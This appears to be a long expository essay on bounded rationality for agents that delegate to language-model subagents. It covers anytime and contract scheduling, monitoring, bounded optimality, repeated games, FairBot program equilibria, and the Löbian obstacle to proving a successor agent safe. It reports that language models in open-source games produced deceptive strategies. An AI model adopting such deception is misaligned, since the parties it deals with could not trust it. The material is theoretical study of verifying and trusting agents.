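Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm in 1991. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it is stopped early. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment and returns its best answer so far. A subagent that looks for a bug and keeps its current best explanation in a file is interruptible. A subagent with 20 minutes to replace the payment library is more like a contract algorithm. It might spend the first 10 minutes removing the old library, so stopping it after 12 would leave the shop unable to take payments.

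*Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz, 2018) notes that contract algorithms are typically easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones. But a parent often doesn't know when it will need an answer, for example because the user may come back at any time. It can still use a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly, with contracts of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and keeping the result of the longest finished run.

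The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract finishes. Just before minute 31, for example, the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes are complete and the 16-minute run is about to end. The parent has an 8-minute answer but could have had a 31-minute one if it had known the deadline, a ratio of 31/8, or about 3.9. In general, the contract of length 2^(k+1) finishes at time 2^(k+2) − 1, and just before then the longest finished run has length 2^k, so the ratio is always below 4. If each contract is a times as long as the one before, the limit is a²/(a − 1). This is smallest at a = 2, where it equals 4, and rises to 4.5 at both a = 1.5 and a = 3.

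No other schedule on one processor can guarantee a ratio below 4 either. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz credit the proof to Zilberstein and colleagues, and a short version goes as follows. Let T_k be the time when the kth contract finishes. Just before T_(k+1), the best finished contract has length T_k − T_(k−1), so a guaranteed ratio of r requires

T_(k+1) ≤ r(T_k − T_(k−1)).

Let g_k = T_(k+1)/T_k be the growth in total time from one contract to the next. Dividing by T_k gives g_k ≤ r(1 − 1/g_(k−1)). When r is less than 4, the right-hand side is always smaller than g_(k−1), because g² − rg + r = 0 has no real solution. So g_k keeps decreasing without converging to a limit, and eventually falls below 1. Total time would then have to decrease, which is impossible, so no such schedule exists.

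With m processors and n separate questions, any one of which the user might ask about, the best possible ratio is (n/m)·((m + n)/n)^((m + n)/m). This is 1.9 for one question on four processors and 9.5 for three questions on one processor. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz consider the 9.5 unfair when the user wants all the answers, because it compares the schedule with one that ignores two of the questions. The ratio is 3.2 when the comparison is with a schedule that knows the deadline and gives each question a third of the time.

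### Predicting the interruption

A parent may have some idea of when the user will return. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) stretches or shrinks the doubling schedule so that one contract finishes exactly at the predicted time. If the prediction is 32 minutes, the last contract runs for about 16 minutes, and the ratio is 2. A parent that was certain of the deadline would run a single 32-minute contract instead. The doubling schedule makes the last contract half as long, but it still guarantees a ratio of at most 4 if the prediction is wrong.

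A parent that accepts a worse guarantee can do better when its prediction is correct. If each contract is three times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio rises to 4.5, but the ratio with a correct prediction falls to 1.5.

If the long contract is set to finish exactly when the user is predicted to return, and the user returns a second early, the contract hasn't finished and the ratio is close to 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore schedule it to finish before the predicted time. Finishing 10% early gives a ratio of 2.2 if the prediction is exact, and the schedule still works if the user is up to 10% early.

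More realistically, the parent might know only that users tend to come back after 20 to 40 minutes. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a schedule can use any probability distribution over return times to bring the average ratio down to about 2.77, while keeping the worst case at 4. If the parent instead has a list of k possible times, the best ratio it can guarantee, whichever one proves correct, is 2^(2 − 1/k). This is 2 for one time, 2.8 for two and 3.2 for three, so a long list is hardly better than no prediction.

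### When one subagent's output feeds another

So far the subagents' results have been separate, but the bug hunter may well need the file list. Its profile then depends on the quality of its input as well as on its time. Researchers call this a conditional performance profile. Zilberstein and Russell showed in the 1990s how to combine such profiles into one for the whole system. For a subagent with profile Q₀ that receives the outputs of subagents 1 to k, Radovilsky and Shimony (2012), in *Observation Subset Selection as Local Compilation of Performance Profiles*, give a formula that, leaving out any outside inputs, comes to

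Q(t) = max Q₀(t₀, Q₁(t₁), …, Q_k(t_k)),

where the maximum is over all ways of dividing t into t₀ + t₁ + … + t_k.

Suppose the explanation of the double charges is worth 60(1 − e^(−t₁))(1 − e^(−0.2t₂)), where t₁ is again the time for the file search and t₂ the time for the bug hunt. With 10 minutes in total, the best split is about 2.8 and 7.2 minutes, which gives a value of 43.0, compared with 37.7 for an equal split. The marginal gains are still equal at the best split, but they are now gains in the value of the final explanation.

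The best split is quite different when the budget is short. With 2 minutes and separate results, the bug hunt got no time. Here, the whole result is worthless if either subagent is left out, so the best split is about 50 seconds for the search and 70 for the bug hunt.

Once the parent has the combined profile, it can treat the pair as a single subagent. In a larger system, it can start with the subagents that need no input and work up, combining profiles at each step. This is efficient when the system is a tree, in which each output goes to only one other subagent. If the file list also goes to a subagent that writes tests, improving the list helps two subagents, and the parent can no longer optimise each branch separately. For general networks, even approximating the best allocation is computationally hard.

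The method also assumes that better input never makes the output worse. Radovilsky and Shimony point out that this assumption fails in some medical and technical diagnosis problems. They avoid it by keeping several possible allocations for each branch until they can consider the whole system. The assumption could also fail for a bug hunter that receives a more complete but much longer file list, because the extra files take up room in its context window.

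### Checking on progress

A parent can set a subagent's budget once, or check its progress and reconsider the budget. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, find that a fixed budget works well if the parent can predict both how fast the answer will improve and how urgently it will be needed. Otherwise monitoring can help, but it takes resources. A language-model parent would use tokens to read the subagent's partial work, which would also take up space in its context window.

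Suppose a bug hunt takes 10 minutes, costs $1 a minute, and has a 50% chance of success, which is worth $20. On average it breaks even. Now suppose the parent can check after 5 minutes whether the subagent is on the right track. It would stop the failing runs at a loss of $5 each and let the others finish at a profit of $10 each, for an average profit of $2.50. The check is therefore worth up to $2.50. If the hunt succeeded 80% of the time, the check would be worth only $1, because the parent would seldom stop a run. The check would also be worth $1 at a 40% success rate, because the parent would average a $1 profit with it and would do best not to start without it.

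For longer tasks, Hansen and Zilberstein calculate the whole policy in advance. They need the probability that an answer of quality q will reach quality q′ after a further time Δt. Let U(q, t) be the value of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, and let C be the cost of a check. At each check the parent chooses Δt, and also whether to look again afterwards, to get the larger of

E[U(q′, t + Δt)] and E[V(q′, t + Δt)] − C.

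The first expression is the value of stopping at t + Δt without another check. In the second, V is the value of following the best policy from then on. Working backwards from the latest possible stopping time gives a table, so the parent only has to look up what to do. Using the table, the parent can check often during an uncertain period and then leave the subagent alone. It can also keep a subagent running through a stretch without progress if large gains usually follow, which it could not do with a rule based only on the next step.

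The table is optimal only if the parent can observe the current quality and that quality contains everything relevant to future progress. Hansen and Zilberstein illustrate the difficulty of observing quality with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. A program knows the length of its current tour but not the length of the shortest one. If the shortest tour is 100 on one map and 250 on another, a tour of 260 is more than twice the optimum on the first map but close to it on the second. The number of suspects on a bug hunter's list has the same weakness as a measure of quality, because the parent doesn't know whether the real cause is among them.

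Whether one subagent should continue can depend on how the others are doing. Carlin and Zilberstein (2011) study agents that each solve part of a larger problem in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*. A parent that can see all the partial results can decide when to stop more easily than agents that each see only their own, but reading each result takes compute.

### Several attempts at one problem

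The parent can also give the same problem to more than one subagent and stop when one of them succeeds. *Optimal Schedules for Parallelizing Anytime Algorithms* (Finkelstein, Markovitch and Rivlin, 2011) gives an example of a search that takes 10 steps half the time, 40 steps a quarter of the time and 160 steps otherwise. A single run takes 55 steps on average. Alternating between two runs after every step reduces the average total across both runs to 49.3 steps. Switching only when a run has just missed a likely finishing point reduces it to 33.75. In that schedule, each run in turn gets 10 steps, then each gets 30 more, and if both are still unfinished, the first continues to the end.

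If the parent can start as many runs as it likes, it should abandon any run that hasn't finished after 10 steps, which brings the average total to only 20 steps. It could instead start two runs at the same time on separate machines. On average, it would then wait 25 steps, but the two runs together would use 50.

Finkelstein and colleagues also tested their method on partly filled Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol must appear exactly once in every row and column. The program had to decide whether at least one of two grids had a solution. Working on one grid alone took 3,777 steps on average. Alternating between the grids took 1,358, and the calculated schedule, with three switches, took 1,177. Most of the gain came from having a second grid to try, and the calculated schedule cut the steps by a further 13%.

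How much time a second attempt saves depends on how running times vary. If a run is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has been going, switching to another identical run gains nothing. Switching helps when a run that hasn't finished by a certain point is probably stuck. The attempts must also fail independently, which two runs of the same model may not do, and there must be a reliable way to recognise success. For example, the double charge appears once in several thousand orders, so a repair that passes a few hundred test orders may not have fixed it.

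### Profiles of language-model subagents

The equal-gains rule also applies to tasks whose value arrives all at once, such as a bug hunt that either finds the cause or doesn't, because the rule needs only the average over many runs. If the chance of finding the bug is the same in every minute, that average is a smooth curve with diminishing returns, like the ones in the example. The unpredictable timing of success makes monitoring more valuable, because the parent can move time away from a subagent that has already succeeded.

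The assumption that answers never get worse is less safe. A travelling-salesman program satisfies it by keeping the shortest tour found so far. A language model that reasons for longer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and the parent can keep the best version only if it can identify it. Identifying the best version may be easy for code with good tests, but for an explanation of a rare fault it may take as much thought as the original task.

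Dean and Boddy also assume that the values of the results add up, and say that relaxing this assumption is problematic. It often fails when subagents edit the same program, since a new payment module is useless if another subagent's database changes break it. Their procedure also assumes that switching between tasks adds almost no overhead. A paused subagent keeps its transcript, but the model may have to reprocess it when the subagent resumes, so the parent should use fairly long time slices.

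The most serious difficulty is probably getting the profiles. Finkelstein and colleagues measured theirs on 50,000 randomly generated squares of the same kind. A parent agent working in an unfamiliar codebase has no comparable sample, and an average over past bugs may be a poor guide to the current one.

The parent doesn't always need precise profiles to split time well. In the 10-minute example with separate results, the split of 3.4 and 6.6 minutes comes within 0.4 of the best possible value even if the bug hunt progresses at half or twice the assumed speed. Confusing the two tasks does much more harm. If the parent gives 6.6 minutes to the file search and 3.4 to the bug hunt, the total falls to 129.7, well below the 137.3 from equal shares. The parent should therefore choose the uneven split over equal shares only if it is at least 69% sure which task is slower.

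## Theory: choosing a subagent's program under fixed limits

A parent agent shapes its subagents' performance profiles when it chooses their models and writes their briefs, and a better brief may help more than another ten minutes. Dividing a budget among subagents treats those profiles as fixed, so it is only part of the parent's problem. The full problem is to choose a whole program for each subagent, within the limits the parent can't change. Russell and Subramanian worked out a theory of this choice for a single agent.

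### Four standards of rationality

They compare four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed, but no real agent can do this in a complex environment because finding the best action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel rational agent (Good called this type II rationality) carries out the best sequence of computations for each decision, but finding that sequence also takes computation, which leads to the regress of metareasoning. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine can run.

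The formal definition covers what the agent does at every moment, including the moments when it is still thinking and does nothing. Let M be the machine and l a program that M can run. Running l in an environment E produces a history of events, and U(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. If the agent might face several environments, with probabilities p(E), the program's value is

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

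and a bounded-optimal program is one for which V is highest:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run.

In tournament chess, for example, U includes losses on time, so a program that always finds the best move but runs out of time has a lower V than one that plays good moves quickly.

This definition avoids the regress of metareasoning because V already includes the effect of everything the program does. If a program spends two seconds deciding how long to think, those two seconds delay its action and lower its V. Another program might skip this step and always think for five seconds, and the better of the two is the one with the higher V. A bounded-optimal program may therefore do no metareasoning. Someone still has to search for the program, but they can do it in advance and use the result for many decisions.

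M stands for whatever the parent can't change, such as the available models, their speeds and their prices. The program l covers everything the parent can choose, including which model to use, what the brief says, when to stop and whether to retry after a failure.

### Three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian prove their main results for a simple agent that has several procedures for making the same decision. Each procedure has a run time t and a quality q, the expected value of acting on its answer. The agent's program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the agent has to act, it uses the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

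If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the quality of its answer and t is its running time in seconds. In both cases the agent can tell in advance which answer it will use, so running any other procedure is a waste.

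With a random deadline, the agent can't tell which answer it will use. Russell and Subramanian's example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the agent runs all three in order, it has an answer of quality 0.2 between seconds 2 and 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that, for an expected quality of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. The last procedure would finish at second 14, too late to contribute.

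The 5-second procedure alone also scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so here a single fixed procedure is as good as any sequence. They tie because quality in this example is exactly proportional to run time. If the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.4, running it first and then the 5-second procedure would score 0.35, while the best single procedure would score 0.32. A quick attempt followed by a careful one is a good way to prepare for an interruption when the first few seconds of thought are the most productive.

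Russell and Subramanian also prove that adding a better procedure to the end of the list never lowers the program's value under a random deadline. The result doesn't hold for a parent that pays by the token, because the extra procedure costs money even if the parent never uses its answer.

They tested the theory on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next arrives. The sorter could use any of 40 neural networks, with slower networks reading more accurately, and it rejected a letter if no network had finished in time. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both reached their peak performance at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better with no extra computing power. When the gaps between letters became more irregular, the single network's performance got worse but the sequence's hardly changed.

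The simulation also tested two rules of thumb. The first, using the network that would finish in time for 90% of letters, did poorly when letters arrived every three seconds or less on average. The second, using the network whose run time equalled the average gap between letters, did far worse than the best single network when that gap was more than five seconds. A developer could make similar mistakes by setting a subagent's time limit at the average of past waiting times, or at the longest time that would have met the deadline in 90% of past cases.

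The sorter can always fall back on its best finished answer because it notices when the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian don't analyse deadlines that come without warning. A parent can handle such deadlines by making the subagent interruptible, for example by having it save each finished answer.

### Nearly optimal programs as building blocks

Exact bounded optimality is a very strict standard, since even a tiny inefficiency disqualifies a program. Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they compare algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar. They call a program l asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that

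V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every n greater than n₀. Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. In other words, the program needs only a machine that is faster by some fixed factor to match the best program in all sufficiently complex environments.

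Under this looser standard, one program can be good enough for every kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian construct such a universal program by taking the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and running them one after another. This is the same doubling schedule used for contract algorithms, and it needs a machine four times as fast.

In the three-procedure example, the universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the 2-second procedure for each of the next two deadlines, and then runs the 7-second procedure. On the faster machine, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is again uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, it scores 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. A program designed for this distribution of deadlines would score 0.58 on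 the faster machine, so the universal program scores only 0.03 less despite being designed without knowledge of the deadline.

A parent can therefore put a universal program into a larger system without knowing how much time the system will have. If the parent can work out how best to divide any known total time among several subagents, it can also apply the doubling construction to the whole group.

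A universal program still needs some information about when to stop. If time costs money and there is no deadline, the program cannot determine when its answer is good enough. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving it a target quality. In a subagent's brief, the target could be "stop when you can reproduce the double charge". The factor of four is also more serious for a parent than in complexity theory, because using four times as many tokens in the same time costs four times as much.

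### Choosing the model, brief and limit together

Bounded optimality compares whole programs, so a parent that chooses each part separately can miss the best combination. Suppose a successful bug fix is worth 10 to the shop, and the parent can use a small or a large model with a short or a detailed brief. Each combination is given the token limit that suits it best.

| Program | Success rate | Cost | Net value |
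|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, short brief | 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Small model, detailed brief | 80% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Large model, short brief | 85% | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Large model, detailed brief | 88% | 3.0 | 5.8 |

If the parent compares the models using the short brief, it chooses the large one. It then tries the detailed brief with the large model, gets a worse result, and keeps the short brief. This gives a net value of 6.5, although the small model with the detailed brief would have given 7.0. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a good brief makes up for a weak model.

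The best program also depends on which tasks the parent will send. Suppose the small model is worth 8 on an easy task and nothing on a hard one, while the large model is worth 7 and 6. If 10% of tasks are hard, always using the small model yields an average of 7.2 per task, and always using the large one yields 6.9. If more than one task in seven is hard, always using the large model is better.

A parent that could sort the tasks perfectly would get 7.8 per task when 10% are hard, only 0.6 more than if it always used the small model. If reading each task closely enough to judge its difficulty lowers that result by more than 0.6, the parent should send everything to the small model and accept that it will fail on the hard tasks. After one of those failures, the choice of model seems obviously wrong, but the policy behind it is still the best one available. Russell and Subramanian make a similar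 point using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department should admit PhD students. They agree with Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

### Finding the best program

The definition specifies which program is best but not how to find it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory. The number of programs that fit in that memory has about 20 million digits, and they admit that they are "not yet ready to announce" which one plays best. They may therefore seem to have only moved the regress from the agent to its designer.

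Moving the search to the designer helps because the designer does it only once. If a search takes resources worth 500 units and the program it finds gains 0.5 units per task, the designer breaks even after 1,000 tasks. This is a good argument for a company that will run the same kind of subagent millions of times, but not for a parent that needs a single subagent for an unusual job.

For restricted classes of programs, the search can also be fast. With n procedures and a random deadline, Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best sequence in a number of steps proportional to n² times the total run time. If the deadline follows an exponential distribution, meaning that it is equally likely to arrive in the next second however long the agent has waited, n² steps are enough. But the algorithm only finds the best way to combine the procedures it is given, so it can't write a better brief.

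The designer can also learn from experience. Suppose a learning algorithm produces procedures that are each within ε of the best possible quality for their run time, and each quality estimate is off by at most ε_q. Russell and Subramanian prove that the program with the highest estimated quality then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may underrate the best program and overrate the one chosen instead.

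By the usual statistical standards, a designer must run each program on about 900 tasks to distinguish one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time. A developer with many users can collect that many results, but a parent in the middle of a job can't, so it should probably start from settings that its developer has tested and change them only when it has a specific reason.

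The learning result also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this is too restrictive, especially if the agent learns, because what it learns may change the situations it meets. They suggest that a small agent may then never settle on one program. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) offers two definitions of settling, one based on the agent's behaviour and one on its performance.

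### Limits on memory in repeated games

In all these examples, the environment doesn't respond to the subagent's limits. But if the shop sends a subagent to negotiate with a supplier's agent, the supplier's agent could take those limits into account. The value of the subagent's program then depends partly on how others react to it, so a less capable program may be worth more than a more capable one.

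The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each. According to classical theory, playing 100 rounds makes no difference if both know the number in advance. They will defect in the last round, because nothing comes after it. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

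This can change if the players have limited memory. Game theorists represent such a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state determines an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. An automaton with two states can play tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to tit for tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, which earns 201. But an automaton needs 100 states to count that far, and one with fewer states can't do better than the 200 it gets by cooperating throughout. So if neither player has more than 99 states, both playing tit for tat is an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

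Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in 1985, which he restates in the survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k and a sufficiently large number of rounds T, if both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium with an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. The automata may therefore have far more states than they need to count the rounds. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis strengthened the result in 1994. As Halpern explains in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, they showed that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if at least one player has fewer than 2^(cT) states, where c is a small constant that depends on how close to full cooperation the payoff should be. If both players have at least 2^(T−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

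A parent that limits its own subagent's memory may make cooperation possible, but the limit doesn't guarantee cooperation, because always defecting remains an equilibrium however small the automata are. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also objects that the cooperative equilibria usually rely on a pattern of moves so complex that following it uses up the automaton's whole capacity. A single misread move can destroy such a pattern.

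A token budget is also the wrong kind of limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a six-token memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, more than the 2⁹⁹ needed to rule out cooperation over 100 rounds. To use Neyman's result, a parent would have to replace the language model with a small fixed program such as tit for tat.

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a smaller memory never helps. An example of such a game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Neyman reports a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath that a larger automaton gains almost nothing in a long game of this kind unless it is exponentially larger than its opponent. The smaller automaton can protect itself by repeating a long random sequence of moves. If the larger one is big enough to work out the sequence, it can win almost every round from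 then on.

### Delegates that cannot make concessions

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, by Gilboa and Samet, studies a repeated game between a finite automaton and an unlimited player. The unlimited player always does best to adapt to whatever the automaton does, and in some games that aren't purely competitive, the automaton can use this to "blackmail" the unlimited player.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a similar advantage. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. If the buyer refuses to pay more, the seller may not believe the refusal is final. But the buyer could send an agent whose board of directors has authorised it to pay at most $16,000. If the board can't meet again for several months and the seller knows this, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent gets a better price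 because it can't offer more.

This works only if the seller can see the limit and nobody can change it in time. A subagent that can ask its parent for permission to pay more loses this advantage, because the seller will tell it to ask. It also fails if the seller has already made a similar commitment, such as promising a third party not to accept less than $19,000. Then there is no sale, even though both sides would have preferred one.

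The parent therefore has to weigh a better price against the risk of no agreement. Suppose ordinary bargaining would end at $17,500, which leaves the buyer $2,500 better off. A binding limit of $16,000 leaves the buyer $4,000 better off if the sale goes through, so the limit is worthwhile only if the risk of losing the sale is below 37.5%.

Schelling's argument is about the delegate's authority, which a parent can limit without limiting the subagent's thinking. A small thinking budget would have the same effect as limited authority only if the other party could see that the subagent couldn't consider a counteroffer. Even then it would be a poor substitute, because the subagent would also be worse at noticing a bad clause in the contract. A negotiating subagent should probably have plenty of tokens and a fixed maximum price.

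### Programs that read each other

Software agents can also play open-source games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the concept of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, one such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Their cooperation is very fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

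In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

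Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other's cooperation depends on a proof about the first. This circularity makes it seem that both searches must run to their limit and fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two FairBots would do, and all of them initially gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

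Two FairBots cooperate when k is large enough because a proof of their cooperation would make them cooperate if it were short enough to find. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. His version turns this conditional statement into an actual proof that they cooperate. The proof has to mention k, but writing k down takes few characters, since a number a thousand times larger has only three more digits. As k increases, the limit on proof length therefore grows much faster than the proof, and above some threshold the proof fits. If k is too small for them to complete any proof, both FairBots defect.

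The two programs don't have to be identical. Critch shows that any two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided both have limits above a certain threshold. If a parent gives its subagent too small a limit to find the proof, raising the other program's limit can't restore cooperation.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also consider a program with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a proof limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. When two of these programs play each other, the limit has the opposite effect to the one it has on FairBot.

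| Both players' program | Very small limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defects unless it proves that the other cooperates (FairBot) | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Cooperates unless it proves that the other defects | Both cooperate | Both defect |

Whether a smaller budget helps therefore depends on what the extra thinking would be used for. In the repeated game, extra memory lets a player plan a profitable defection in the last round, so a limit on memory can protect cooperation. FairBot needs its budget to check that cooperation is safe, so cutting the budget ends cooperation. Programs that trust by default cooperate on a small budget, but any program that always defects can exploit them. In each case, a limit can affect the other player's choice only if that player knows about it, so a parent that secretly cuts its subagent's budget gets none of the strategic benefit.

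A search with a large limit on proof length could take a huge amount of computation in practice. The simplest search tries every string in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. But Critch and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A parent could therefore save its subagent a lot of computation by supplying a likely proof to check. Critch and colleagues left open whether two FairBots with a realistic search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but conjectured that they could.

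The programs also don't have to be perfectly predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a version that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If two such programs have large limits, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

The main obstacle for a language model is that a proof about its behaviour would have to deal with billions of weights. FairBot would almost certainly find no such proof and would defect, even if the model was going to cooperate. A subagent could instead submit a short program that it writes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play this way and found that they produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) avoids formal proofs by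 using a language model to interpret the opponent's code. This is much more practical, but the model can misread the code, so the subagent loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

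## Theory: what a parent can guarantee about the agents it creates

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, so no program can exploit it. A parent could likewise start an agent only after proving that it will do no harm. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious difficulty with this plan. If the new agent also acts on proofs and uses the same proof system as its parent, the parent generally can't prove that the new agent's proofs are reliable. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem.

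### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". T can express such statements about itself because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In words, T proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it proves anyway.

The derivation relies on three properties of □. Whenever T proves A, it also proves □A. T proves that □A implies □□A. And T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. The other ingredient is a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves □P → P, it also proves each of these lines:

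1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2.
4. □L → □□L, by the second property.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, the assumption.
7. □L → P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, because T proves line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

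### Approving an agent that uses the same proof system

Suppose the shop's coding agent wants to hand the project over to a successor, and both of them act only on proofs in T. Let Safe(b) mean that action b does no harm. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that

the successor takes b → □Safe(b).

But the parent needs to know that the action really is safe:

the successor takes b → Safe(b).

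To get from the first statement to the second, the parent must prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b the successor could take. One of those actions might be deleting the customer database. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(delete) → Safe(delete) only if it also proves Safe(delete), which is false. So if T proves only true statements, the parent can't find the proof it needs, even though the successor would never delete the database.

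The parent also can't prove that the successor will never find a proof of Safe(delete). An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that T doesn't prove some statement would show that T is consistent. The parent can use its general argument only if every action open to the successor is provably safe, and then it doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning.

If the successor searches only for proofs up to a certain length, the parent can check every string up to that length and confirm that none proves Safe(delete). This check takes about as long as the successor's own search. The limit also doesn't remove the general difficulty, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to limited searches too.

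The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. Game theorists and computer scientists use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones have the same three properties as □, and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

Engineers routinely prove particular facts about particular programs despite the obstacle. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests in its technical research agenda that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But it considers verifying an artificial general running a whole war a different problem, because the general needs far more freedom to devise its own plans. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise lists the obstacle among the difficulties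 agents face in verifying more capable successors.

### Approving a weaker successor

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can prove that if T₀ proves an action safe, then the action is safe, so it can approve a successor that uses T₀.

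That successor can't approve another agent like itself. If the parent starts with T₃, its successors can use T₂, T₁ and T₀, and then the line ends. The parent could start with a system T_ω that includes every Tₙ, but its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, and only n more handovers could follow. Any descending series of such systems ends after finitely many steps, however high it starts.

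The agent also loses some of its ability to reason with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins whatever the order of the cuts. T₀ can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it can't prove it for all heights at once, as T₁ can. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1936 that some theorems have much shorter proofs in a stronger system. A weaker successor may therefore need a much larger thinking budget even for the conclusions it can still reach.

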